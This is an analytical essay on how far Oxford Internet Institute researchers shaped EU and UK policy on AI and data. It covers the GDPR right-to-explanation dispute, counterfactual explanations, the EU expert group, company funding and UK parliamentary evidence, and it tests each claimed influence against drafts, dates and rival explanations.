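# The Oxford Internet Institute's influence on EU and UK AI and data policy

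## The institute, its advisory posts and how influence can be checked

The Oxford Internet Institute (OII) is a department of the University of Oxford that studies how the internet, data and artificial intelligence affect society. Andrew Graham, an economist at Balliol College, and Derek Wyatt, then a Labour MP, separately came up with versions of the idea in the late 1990s, and the university announced the department in May 2001. Advising governments was part of the plan from the start. In the founding announcement, which Democracies Online Newswire circulated, the university promised policy recommendations as well as research. *Internet flagship steams ahead*, in Times Higher Education, quotes Graham as saying that the institute would feed ideas into government while keeping its "independence from both government and any major company".

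The Shirley Foundation, the charity of the software entrepreneur Dame Stephanie Shirley, gave £10 million, and the Higher Education Funding Council for England added £5 million of public money. In *The Origins of the Oxford Internet Institute*, Graham recalls that Shirley made matching public money a condition of her support. The question of company money is slightly older than the OII. Graham also recalls numerous meetings in 1998 and 1999 with Microsoft and the computer firm ICL/Fujitsu about what to do with the college building that now houses the institute.

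The Oxford Internet Institute (OII) reports that 48% of its 2024–25 income came from tuition fees, 33% from research, 14% from endowments and 5% from other activity. Supporters in the last category include RELX, a publishing and data company, and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which makes AI policy. The breakdown doesn't list company funding separately, so it doesn't show how far the OII depends on companies.

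Six researchers matter most for the institute's influence on policy. Sandra Wachter, a lawyer, is Professor of Technology and Regulation at the OII and also holds a Humboldt professorship at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany, according to the OII's *Programme on the Governance of Emerging Technologies*. Her regular co-author Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist, is the OII's Professor of Data Ethics and Policy. He used that title in October 2026, when he and Wachter wrote about AI companies' warnings of existential risk in *Expert Comment* (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2026). Chris Russell, the third member of the team, works on computer vision and algorithmic fairness. *Associate Professor of AI, Government and Policy appointed* (Russell, 2023) announced his appointment.

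Luciano Floridi, a philosopher, held the OII's chair in the philosophy and ethics of information during most of the events below. He has since left and, according to Dartmouth's *Luciano Floridi*, is now at the University of Bologna and at Yale, where he directs the Digital Ethics Center. Victoria Nash works on child safety online at the OII and directed the institute until December 2025. In October 2025, the institute named Scott Hale to succeed her in January 2026 (Oxford Internet Institute, 2025). Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist who studies video games, social media and well-being, is the OII's Professor of Technology and Human Behaviour (University of Oxford, *Professor Andrew Przybylski*).

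### Telling influence from a mention

Research can reach policy through citations, parliamentary evidence and advisory posts, and each leaves a different kind of record. A citation in an official document shows that someone involved in drafting it knew of the paper, but very little about how they used it. When a researcher gives evidence to a parliamentary committee, anyone can use the transcript to compare what the researcher asked for with what the committee recommended. A seat on a government advisory body gives the researcher the most direct involvement, but these bodies publish their advice collectively. Unless drafts survive or members talk about the process, it is very hard to tell who proposed a sentence and who only accepted it.

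So it helps to ask the same questions of every claimed success:

1. Did officials have the research before them when they wrote? A footnote, a transcript or a dated submission can show this.
2. Did the text change afterwards? This needs an earlier draft. If the passage was already there, the research can't have put it there.
3. Could something else explain the change? Other experts may have asked for the same thing, or the drafters may have borrowed the idea from an older law.

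Most claims of influence are well supported on the first question but come with no evidence on the others. The last question is the hardest to answer, because a public consultation may draw dozens of responses that ask for much the same amendment, and officials rarely record which of them persuaded anyone.

British universities have a financial reason to make such claims. The Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national assessment that guides public research funding, has since 2014 graded the impact of research as well as the research itself. Impact means an effect on, change in or benefit to the economy, society, public policy or other areas outside academia, and it made up a quarter of the overall result in 2021. Universities document it in impact case studies, which *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 Impact Case Studies* (Stevenson, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes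 as five-page documents on a project's research and its impact. The 2021 round produced more than 6,000 of them. The OII contributed to eight, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Impact*.

A case study is useful because it includes dates, publications and up to ten corroborating sources that a sceptic can check. But the university picks its best stories, writes them itself and stands to gain money and rank if the panel believes them. The form has no section for rival explanations, so even a scrupulous author has nowhere obvious to say that the committee would probably have done the same thing anyway.

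*Increasing Transparency and Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, the University of Oxford's 2021 case study on Wachter's work, claims that her research shaped European guidance on automated decisions and informed UK parliamentary inquiries. It also claims that Google and Amazon built her methods into their products.

### Floridi and the EU's expert group

Floridi's seat on the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence is the most prominent that anyone at the OII has held. The European Commission appointed the group in 2018 to advise it on ethics and policy, and the group's own guidelines list him as a member under the University of Oxford. The group had 52 members, around half of whom represented industry, according to Williams (2019) in *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*. One member organisation, the trade association DigitalEurope, represented Google, Facebook,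 Amazon, Microsoft and Apple.

In April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines set out four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and seven requirements based on them, such as human oversight, privacy and accountability. "Explicability" means roughly that people should be able to find out how a system works and who answers for it.

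Floridi's influence is unusually easy to trace here. In late 2018 he and twelve co-authors published *AI4People*, a framework that condensed dozens of existing ethical principles into five: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. The expert group's first draft, from December 2018, used the same five and credited the AI4People project by name. The final version dropped beneficence and reworded others, but kept the unusual term "explicability".

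It is less clear how much of that is due to Floridi personally. Four of the five principles had been standard in medical ethics for decades, and a committee looking for principles in 2018 might well have chosen them without help. The fifth, explicability, is the distinctive addition. At least three of his co-authors, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi, also sat on the expert group. The evidence therefore points to a group of people, with Floridi as lead author.

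Another member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, told Williams that he and a machine-learning expert spent six months drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. These included lethal autonomous weapons and social scoring of citizens. He said industry representatives and others then insisted that the phrase not appear, and the published text uses "critical concerns" instead. This is one participant's account, but it is a good reason not to read the guidelines as any single member's views.

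Recital 27 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists the guidelines' seven requirements as principles and describes them as non-binding. Recitals explain a law and help courts interpret it, but they impose no duties. Article 95, on voluntary codes of conduct, also refers to the EU's ethical guidelines. These references alone would show a mostly symbolic link, but there is stronger evidence in the explanatory memorandum to the Commission's 2021 proposal. There the Commission wrote that it had derived the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which are binding, from the group's guidelines. This still doesn't link the Act to Floridi, because the Commission took up the seven practical requirements, whereas AI4People's influence appears in the guidelines' higher-level principles.

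In *Towards better governance of emerging technologies*, the University of Oxford also claims that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's test for discrimination in AI "influenced" the Act. The test uses statistics to measure whether a system disadvantages a protected group after accounting for relevant differences between people. Oxford cites no article, draft or amendment to support the claim. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias but does not prescribe a particular measure, so the claim needs more evidence than Oxford gives.

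The group's second major document, a set of policy and investment recommendations from June 2019, drew sharper criticism. In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020), Michael Veale, a law lecturer at University College London, found "significant deficits in a range of areas". He objected to how the group had framed the problem and whose expertise it had drawn on. He also argued that it had failed to acknowledge the power and infrastructure on which the modern information economy rests. DigitalEurope had by then denied that the group tilted towards industry, but that denial doesn't address Veale's complaint about power, which would apply whoever the members were.

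### Other seats, past and present

Floridi also sat on the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the UK government set up in 2018 to advise it on data and AI, and was named in the government's announcement of the board. According to Williams, Floridi also advised the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, and served briefly on an AI ethics board at Google. Oxford counts the OII team's contributions to the Centre's reports among its achievements. Those contributions may well have been good, but because an OII professor sat on the Centre's board, the Centre's use of the work is weaker evidence that people with no connection to the institute found it persuasive.

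Wachter served on a Commission group on the ethics of driverless vehicles. An old biography of her, kept in the Live Forever Club's *Sandra Wachter*, mentions the post, and the group's September 2020 report lists her as a member. The report makes twenty recommendations, on road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. Wachter works on three of those five subjects, so she may have influenced the report, but the Commission may also have chosen her because it already wanted those subjects covered.

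Her current profile lists different roles, including ones with a European Parliament working group on AI liability, UNESCO and a UK police ethics guidance group. These entries are self-reported and give no dates or description of what she did. An advisory role may also have no effect on policy for reasons unrelated to the adviser. For example, the Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025. Mittelstadt has been on an advisory board of the International Association of Privacy Professionals since January 2023, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Prof. Brent Mittelstadt*. The association is a professional body, not a government one.

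Przybylski has recently held advisory posts with both government and industry. He discloses in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Capturing the Digital Footprints of Video Game Play* that he belongs to the College of Experts at the UK's culture department. In 2025 he advised the science department on research into smartphones, social media and children, a project led by the University of Cambridge. That year he also advised Google's expert group on young people and technology and OpenAI's council on well-being and AI. He says he gives any industry fees to charity.

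Official lists can also miss a connection. The government's *Growing up in an Online World* panel advises on children's use of technology, and no member declares a post at the OII in the *Register of interests for the members of the Expert Panel* (2026). But one member, Netta Weinstein of the University of Reading, declares a directorship at Przybylski Consultations Ltd, several papers with Przybylski and one with Wachter and Mittelstadt. Another member, Amy Orben of Cambridge, has also published with Przybylski. None of this is improper, and researchers in a small field do write papers together, but the institute's ideas may still reach the panel through these members.

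### Company money

Funding is a concern because Google and its AI company DeepMind have paid for work at the OII on how to hold algorithms to account, and the same researchers advise the governments that regulate Google. Oxford itself lists DeepMind among Wachter's funders in the case study.

Williams published the fullest account in 2019, using freedom of information requests. Google had given Oxford as a whole at least £17 million over five years, much of it for technical research. In January 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi published an article arguing that European data law gives people no right to an explanation of automated decisions. The three then received a Google grant to work on the principles behind auditing such decisions. The OII said the grant had paid for a workshop inside the company. Later that year DeepMind agreed to fund a project on explainable and accountable algorithms,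 which Wachter led from January 2018. Williams found that two papers Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote after that date, on closely related subjects, did not acknowledge the DeepMind money. Other academics told him that disclosure would have been normal practice.

The institute answered that only a small proportion of its funding comes from business, that outside money does not compromise its research, and that it names its corporate supporters on its website. It also pointed to recent papers in which Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge DeepMind's support while criticising the industry and calling for stricter regulation. Disclosure has since improved, but unevenly. Wachter now lists DeepMind on her OII profile, but Oxford's page on the research programme she runs with Mittelstadt and Russell lists seven funders without including DeepMind. One possible explanation is that the grant belonged to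 Wachter and not to the programme. The institute also receives private money from a German foundation, which funds its programme on AI and government, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's page *Dr Chris Russell*. Russell's post is named after the foundation's founder, Dieter Schwarz, who owns the Lidl supermarkets.

The dates help somewhat in judging whether the funding changed the advice. The article on the right to explanation came out before either of the grants that Williams describes, so those grants did not buy its conclusion. Wachter's proposal for counterfactual explanations is a more awkward case. These explanations tell a rejected applicant what would have had to be different, such as a higher income. Oxford itself says the method explains decisions while protecting commercial interests, and Google adopted it. A company would prefer this method to a duty to open its systems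 to inspection. But a researcher can support it for good reasons, and a company's preference for it doesn't show that the company paid for the conclusion.

Williams's account doesn't show that any recommendation changed because of a grant. The papers critical of industry count somewhat against that suspicion, as does the October 2026 essay in which Mittelstadt and Wachter urge the public to demand more from AI companies than promises of growth. But funding could still lead researchers to study how a company should explain a decision, for example, rather than whether it should be making the decision at all. Checking this would require the grant agreements and a record of the projects that never found a funder. In 2019 the OII would not even tell Williams how much the individual Google grants were worth.

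## European Union rules on explaining automated decisions

In 2016, many researchers and journalists believed that the EU's new General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would entitle people to an explanation of any decision an algorithm made about them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, which went online that December and appeared in a law journal the following year. Oxford's claims about European data law are based mostly on this paper and a second one, from October 2017, which proposed a new way to explain decisions.

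### Does the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR guarantees people only general information about how an automated system works, including what data it uses and which factors count most. On their reading, the GDPR does not guarantee a person turned down for a loan an explanation of why the lender's system rejected them in particular.

Their argument depends partly on a difference between Recital 71 and Article 22(3). Recital 71, which isn't binding, lists safeguards for people subject to automated decisions, including a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". The binding safeguards in Article 22(3) include the rights to have a human step in, to put one's point of view and to contest the decision, but not a right to an explanation. The three authors thought the omission was deliberate, because the European Parliament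 had proposed a binding right to an explanation during the negotiations and the final article didn't include it.

Article 15 lets people ask a company for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and for its "envisaged consequences". Articles 13 and 14 use the same words for what a company must tell people around the time it obtains their data, when there is usually no decision to explain yet. "Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the ..." concludes that the wording can't require more in Article 15 than in the other two.

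Article 22 covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company might avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software outputs. The authors also pointed out that the article could be read as either a prohibition on such decisions or a right to object to them. The difference matters because people are unlikely to object if they don't know that a decision about them is automated. The authors regarded these as defects and recommended that legislators add a binding right to explanation.

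In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that Articles 13 to 15 do create a right to explanation, even though the articles never use the phrase. On their reading, information is "meaningful" only if an ordinary person can understand it and use it to exercise their other rights, such as contesting a decision. They also doubted that general information about a system could be separated from information about a particular decision. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, someone who knows how it works and what data went in can work out why it produced a given result.

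The dispute is partly about method. The OII authors read Article 15 alongside Articles 13 and 14, which use the same wording, while Selbst and Powles read it in light of what people need the information for. The comparison with Article 13 is the weaker part of the OII argument, because people can use Article 15 after a decision, when there is something specific to explain. But the drafting history favours the OII authors. Either side could reasonably have expected to win in court.

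### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) then proposed counterfactual explanations, which companies could offer whatever the law required. In the paper's example, a lender refuses someone a loan because their annual income is £30,000 and tells them it would have offered the loan at £45,000. The applicant learns which fact mattered and how far it fell short, without learning how the model works internally.

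To find such an explanation, a computer searches for the smallest change to the person's data that produces the desired result. In slightly simplified notation, the method solves:

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, x′ is the altered version, f is the model and y′ is the result the person wants. The first term is large when the altered data still produces the wrong result. The second, d, measures how far the altered data is from the real data. Keeping the model fixed, the computer solves for x′ repeatedly, raising the weight λ each time, until the model's output is close enough to y′.

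The explanation a person receives depends on how d measures distance. The authors tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, entrance exam score and earlier grades. They asked what changes would raise one student's below-average prediction to average. The first answer raised the student's earlier grades from 3.3 to 3.7, barely changed the exam score and set race, which could only be 0 or 1, to −0.65. After the authors adjusted d for how widely each variable normally varies, the answer for the same student and model was to raise the exam score from 30.5 to 33 and change nothing else. A company that chooses the distance measure therefore has some control over which reasons people are given.

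Wachter and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a single counterfactual may point to something the person can't change even though another route to approval exists, so they suggest offering several. They also want companies to give these explanations for favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones, and for decisions that humans help to make, which goes well beyond the GDPR.

The method appeals to companies because it lets them keep their systems closed, but this is also its main limitation. A loan applicant can learn from a counterfactual that more income would have helped, but not whether the lender should be using income that way.

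### The regulators' guidelines

In its 2021 case study for the national research assessment, the University of Oxford claims that the EU's data protection authorities "fixed the loopholes" that Wachter had identified. The authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, adopted a draft of their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* on 3 October 2017, took public comments, and adopted the final version on 6 February 2018.

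| | Draft, October 2017 | Final version, February 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Must be more than "a token gesture" | Same phrase |
| Article 22 | A prohibition | A prohibition, with a much longer defence of this reading |
| Article 15 | Gives no right to an explanation of a particular decision | Same view, but companies should also give the general weight of each factor |
| Reading list | Edwards and Veale, but no OII paper | Adds both OII papers |

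Oxford's main example, the sentence about token gestures, does answer a problem that the OII paper raised. But that sentence and the reading of Article 22 as a prohibition were already in the draft, before either OII paper appeared on the reading list. The authorities therefore didn't learn these points from the OII between the two versions.

The authorities could still have learned them earlier, since the right-to-explanation paper had been public for nine months when they adopted the draft, and officials don't list everything they read. They could also have learned them indirectly, because the draft's reading list includes *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), by the law scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, which discusses the OII paper. But the authorities could have written the sentence without reading anything from Oxford, because the worry about token humans was much older. In 2001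 the law professor Lee Bygrave had argued, about the GDPR's predecessor, that a decision still counts as automated if nobody actively assesses the computer's result before making it official.

The additions to the reading list are better evidence that the OII's work reached the regulators. The Article 29 Working Party says it consulted both OII papers on 13 December 2017, so someone looked them up while revising the draft. As Oxford points out, the list opens with the statement that the guidelines "take account of" its contents. But the list has about thirty entries, including a *New York Times* article about algorithms in city services, and doesn't show what the authorities took from any of them.

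The longer defence of the prohibition is the most substantial change that might have come from the OII, but other respondents are more likely to have prompted it. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank with corporate members, had objected to the draft, arguing that Article 22 gives people a right to invoke, not a prohibition. The final version rebuts that kind of argument at length. It notes, for example, that the law allows automated decisions with a person's explicit consent, an exception that would make little sense if Article 22 were only a right to object, because nobody can consent and object to the same thing. The authorities seem to have been answering their critics, although the OII paper's discussion of the ambiguity may have helped them.

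Oxford also claims, wrongly, that the guidelines cite Wachter's counterfactuals as good examples of explainable AI. The word "counterfactual" appears in the final version only on the reading list, in the title of the counterfactuals paper. The closest thing in the main text is an example of an insurer whose app compares fictional drivers and shows customers how driving more carefully could lower their premiums. That example was already in the draft the authorities adopted on 3 October 2017, and the reading list dates the paper to 6 October, three days later.

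Oxford's case study doesn't mention the closest match between the guidelines and the OII's work. Both versions of the guidelines say that Article 15 doesn't entitle people to an explanation of a particular decision, which is what Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had argued. Wachter and colleagues noticed this at the time, calling the October draft "very ambiguous" but saying it seemed to support their reading. The guidelines thus agree with the OII's most distinctive claim, though there is still no evidence that the paper caused this. The match is also hard to reconcile with an account of closing loopholes, since the authorities left this gap open.

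### The Court of Justice decides

Regulators' guidelines show how they read the law, but only the EU Court of Justice can settle what it means. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition. It also held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, which makes it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by adding a human at the last step.

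The right to explanation came up in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment suggested that the customer might not pay. The customer asked the credit agency how it had reached that result, and the agency resisted, citing trade secrets.

Advocate General Jean Richard de la Tour, who advised the Court, gave his opinion in September 2024. He listed the OII paper among nine academic works in footnote 20, but relied on Selbst and Powles for his reasoning and concluded that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation. He therefore rejected the OII paper's central claim, although the opinion would count as a success for the OII in a tally of citations.

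The Court reached the same conclusion on 27 February 2025. It held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data to reach a particular result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so handing over an algorithm or a complex formula isn't enough. Much as Selbst and Powles had, the Court based its reasoning on the purpose of the explanation, which is to help people understand a decision so that they can contest it. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

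The 2016 paper's main conclusion no longer reflects the law, but the ambiguity it described was real, and the regulators had read Article 15 in the same way.

The judgment gave more support to the OII's other idea, counterfactual explanations. In paragraph 62 the Court suggested that, for profiling of this sort, it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is very close to that idea. A credit agency could probably follow the suggestion by telling the customer that a higher income or one fewer unpaid bill would have produced a passing score.

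Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's method, however, looks for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, which the Court did not mention. The Court also left it to the Austrian court to decide whether such information would be enough, and it still expected people to be able to understand which of their data the company had used and how. The OII authors offered counterfactuals as a way to go beyond what the law required, whereas the Court treated something similar as a possible way to meet a legal duty.

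The judgment cites no academic work, so it doesn't show where the judges got the idea. By 2025 counterfactual explanations were common in research on explainable AI, largely because of the OII paper, and the judges or their advisers may well have come across them. But they could also have reached the idea without the research, since a sensible bank clerk might tell a rejected applicant what would have changed the answer.

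### The AI Act and the digital omnibus

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act now provides an explicit right to explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right still applies if an employee approves the result. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

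This right closes the gap that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had complained about in 2016, but only for high-risk systems. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include it. The European Parliament added it in 2023, after civil society groups had campaigned for rights for people affected by AI. The OII paper had helped to make the gap well known, but that does not show that it caused the amendment.

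A more direct OII proposal had less success. In 2022 Floridi and colleagues at Oxford published capAI, a procedure that companies could use to check whether their AI systems met the Act's requirements. It included an internal review and a public scorecard. The final Act doesn't mention capAI and leaves most of the technical detail to European standards bodies. Companies can use the procedure voluntarily, but following it gives them no special legal protection.

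In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. The conditions are much the same as today's exceptions: a contract, a law or explicit consent. The important change is that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The Article 29 Working Party had said that, under the existing article, an automated decision isn't "necessary" for a contract if an effective and less intrusive method exists. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the change, and the existing article applies until they adopt it.

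### The Dutch minister's apology

Wachter and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that explanations of single decisions are a poor way to find discrimination. Bias against a group usually shows up only in statistics on many people. Their later measure, conditional demographic disparity, is meant to detect such bias. It is a protected group's share of the unfavourable decisions minus its share of the favourable ones, calculated separately among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as type of education, and then averaged.

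According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Research impact* page, the non-profit Algorithm Audit used this measure in 2024 to uncover discrimination in "educational AI" in the Netherlands, leading to a formal apology from the education minister. The discrimination and the apology were real, but the rest of the claim doesn't fit the dates.

The case concerned DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Students living away from their parents get more money, and DUO sent inspectors to check whether some of them actually lived away from home. It chose whom to visit partly by a risk score based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' home. In June 2023 journalists reported that inspectors were disproportionately visiting students with a migration background. The minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, stopped the risk-based checks and commissioned an investigation from the accountancy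 firm PwC, while DUO hired Algorithm Audit for a separate inquiry.

Dijkgraaf apologised on 1 March 2024 in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2024). He wrote that he had concluded from PwC's investigation that indirect discrimination had occurred. PwC had no data on individual students' backgrounds, so it used the share of residents with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood. He also wrote that the selection system used only fixed rules, with no AI or machine learning.

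Algorithm Audit's first report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), went to parliament on the same day. The minister's letter draws on DUO's inquiry, but as an addition to PwC's findings. The researcher who led Algorithm Audit's quantitative work gives the report more credit, writing in *Policy work* that the apology was based on its conclusions. Dijkgraaf had both reports, so Algorithm Audit's may have strengthened his case. But Algorithm Audit could not have used the OII's measure to compare students by migration background, because it didn't have that data either.

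The data arrived on 6 May, according to Algorithm Audit (2024). Its second report reached parliament on 22 May, nearly three months after the apology. Even this report may not have used the OII's measure, conditional demographic disparity. Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB bias analysis indirect discrimination* doesn't mention that measure when it describes the report's methods. It lists plots of demographic parity, which compare groups' overall shares without the adjustment that distinguishes the OII's version.

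The OII may have taken the wrong order of events from Algorithm Audit. A timeline in Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB* dates the apology to 22 May, but the minister's letter of that date, published by the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, refers to the apology he had made on 1 March. The second report did strengthen the evidence. Dijkgraaf wrote that the bias now looked worse than PwC's work had suggested, and that he would use the findings to design a new system of checks.

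## Evidence to the UK Parliament on algorithms and AI

Wachter's work on explanations reached the UK Parliament in 2017, while MPs and peers were deciding how British law should apply the GDPR. Oxford claims the work informed a House of Commons inquiry and led peers to propose amendments to the Data Protection Bill. Parliament publishes transcripts, written evidence and numbered amendments, so these claims are easier to check than those about European regulators.

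### The algorithms inquiry

The Commons Science and Technology Committee launched its inquiry into algorithms in decision-making on 28 February 2017. An early general election ended it that spring, according to *The Debate about Algorithms*, an article from the IMA, a professional body for mathematicians. The committee restarted the inquiry on 13 September, according to UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making inquiry*. The idea for the inquiry came from outside Oxford. Stephanie Mathisen of the charity Sense about Science made the case for it, according to the committee's *Algorithms in decision-making*.

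The OII's paper on the right to explanation reached the committee before anyone from the OII appeared in person. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS evidence on the use of algorithms in decision making* (April 2017) quotes the paper's doubts about whether the right exists and asks the UK to develop the right when it adopts the GDPR. This is good evidence of influence because another organisation used the paper to argue for a change in the law.

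The OII also sent its own written evidence. It repeated the paper's point that the right appears only in a non-binding recital, and described how audits could record when and how automated decisions harm people.

Wachter gave evidence on 14 November 2017, alongside witnesses from the civil liberties group Liberty and the Law Society. In the transcript, the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017), she builds on the paper's legal argument. She said the GDPR would let people contest some automated decisions, but doubted that this would mean much to someone who didn't know what they were contesting. She then suggested using counterfactuals to give people the reasons for a decision. For example, a loan applicant who learns from a counterfactual that the lender has their income wrong can point out the mistake.

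The MPs had already heard about counterfactuals from two other witnesses that morning. Hetan Shah, the Royal Statistical Society's executive director, described the idea in the previous session and said that "one of the members of your next panel" supported it. Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute, where Wachter also held a fellowship, told the MPs they would hear more about it later. At least one of the two was passing on Wachter's work, so they don't count as independent support.

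Wachter made several other proposals:

- The safeguards should cover decisions that are "solely or predominantly automated". People may want a human involved in sensitive decisions without losing their rights as a result.
- A trusted third party, such as the Information Commissioner, could inspect a company's code without revealing its trade secrets.
- Algorithms for sensitive uses, such as criminal justice, could need a certificate before anyone deploys them.
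- The law needs a new definition of personal data, because companies also judge people using anonymised data and data about others.

Her invitation shows that the committee thought she was worth hearing, but not that it had accepted her argument. The Science and Technology Committee's *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018) lists her as one of 21 witnesses. The others included Google, Microsoft, Experian and a police force. Committees don't choose witnesses from the whole field of experts. The political scientist Marc Geddes studied Commons witnesses from 2013–14 and found that men and people based in London were over-represented. Committee staff usually suggest the names, and a written submission is one way to get noticed by them. The OII had sent one, as had nearly all the other organisations represented that morning.

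### What the committee recommended

The Science and Technology Committee published its report on 23 May 2018, two days before the GDPR began to apply. The report cites Wachter or the OII in at least eight paragraphs, on subjects from crime hotspots to unreadable terms and conditions. Most of these citations are background, but one affected the conclusions. The committee credits the OII with pointing out that the right to explanation appears only in a recital. Two paragraphs later, it adopts the OII's reading of the law in its own conclusion that the government "has not gone beyond the GDPR's non-binding provisions".

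The Science and Technology Committee was more cautious about what to do. It called the right to explanation "a key part of achieving accountability", but recommended only that the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the Information Commissioner consider the scope for such safeguards. It also wanted the government to publish explanations of algorithms by default when they affect people's rights and liberties, and asked the Centre how to make explanations good enough for a reasonable person to challenge a decision. That standard is close to Wachter's argument about contesting decisions. However, Weller had told the MPs much the same thing an hour or so earlier, saying he would want to understand an algorithm's conclusion in a way that let him disagree with it.

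The committee's report described counterfactuals respectfully, alongside Google's suggestion of dashboards, but made no recommendation about them. The committee warned that decisions a human merely rubber-stamps fall into a "grey area" that might leave people unprotected. Wachter had also raised this problem, but the report attributes it to the mathematicians' institute and University College London (UCL). The committee didn't take up her suggestion to extend the law to "predominantly" automated decisions. AlgorithmWatch's *United Kingdom*, a survey by a campaign group, later judged that the inquiry had identified the key issues but was "thin on specific policy recommendations".

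The government replied on 10 September 2018. Computer Weekly's *Government positive to Science and Technology Committee's report on algorithms* (2018) called the response "overwhelmingly positive", and ministers accepted much of what the committee said about open data and the Centre's work. They were less receptive to the call for a right to explanation. According to Civil Service World's *Government snubs call for algorithms 'right to explanation'*, the government said the Centre would keep reviewing whether existing regulation was adequate, but didn't address the lack of a legal way to challenge algorithmic decisions.

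Norman Lamb, the committee's chair, was still calling for more openness afterwards in Civil Service World's *Science committee chair seeks clarity on ICO's role in algorithms oversight*. But the committee's request was easy to put off because it had asked others to consider a right rather than telling the government to create one.

### The Data Protection Bill amendments

Wachter gave evidence to the Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 31 October 2017. The University of Oxford says that the Lords "subsequently" submitted amendments to the Data Protection Bill, four of which (numbers 74, 119, 134 and 183) "directly speak to" her evidence. But the list of amendments that Oxford cites is dated 24 October, a week before she testified, so her testimony can't have prompted them.

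Her paper could still have influenced amendments 74 and 134, since it had been public for ten months. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who proposed them, had chaired the AI committee, so he had a professional reason to follow this research. Under the amendments, a decision would have counted as "based solely on automated processing", and so been covered by the rules, unless a human was meaningfully involved. The OII paper had described the same problem of token human involvement.

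Other people were also pressing for similar changes. The European regulators' draft guidelines, with their sentence about token gestures, had come out three weeks before the list. UCL's evidence to the Commons inquiry used the phrase "meaningful human input", which peers also used when they returned to the subject in December. Privacy International (2017) sent peers draft amendments with an annex on automated decisions. Privacy Laws & Business' *PL&B brings your concerns on the Data Protection Bill* describes Lord Clement-Jones inviting data protection practitioners to send him papers on the Bill.

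The other two amendments, 119 and 183, concerned explanations. According to Oxford, amendment 183 would have created a right to information about public bodies' decisions "based on algorithmic profiling". The Bill already let people ask for the reasoning behind the processing of their data, but only when the intelligence services processed it. That wording followed a Council of Europe data protection convention, which gave peers another possible model for a wider right.

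The Lords debated the definition on 13 November. The minister said he agreed with Lord Clement-Jones about what the phrase meant but thought the amendments unnecessary, according to the official record reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection Bill [HL]* (2017). He told peers, "Mere human presence or token human involvement will not be enough".

Supporters tried again on 13 December. According to Parallel Parliament, they warned that German courts had read "solely" narrowly under the GDPR's predecessor. This argument may have come partly from Wachter's paper, which she had told MPs examined German and Austrian credit-scoring cases, although a data protection lawyer could have known the cases anyway. The Data Protection Act 2018 passed without the definition. Oxford acknowledges that the four amendments "were later dropped", but says that Wachter's research put the issue "firmly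 on the policy agenda".

The same debates contain a clearer example of outside influence. Liberty was campaigning against automated decisions that affect human rights, and its witness had told MPs about the amendment it wanted. In the Lords, a peer arguing for that amendment thanked Liberty by name for its work on the Bill, according to Parallel Parliament. That amendment also failed.

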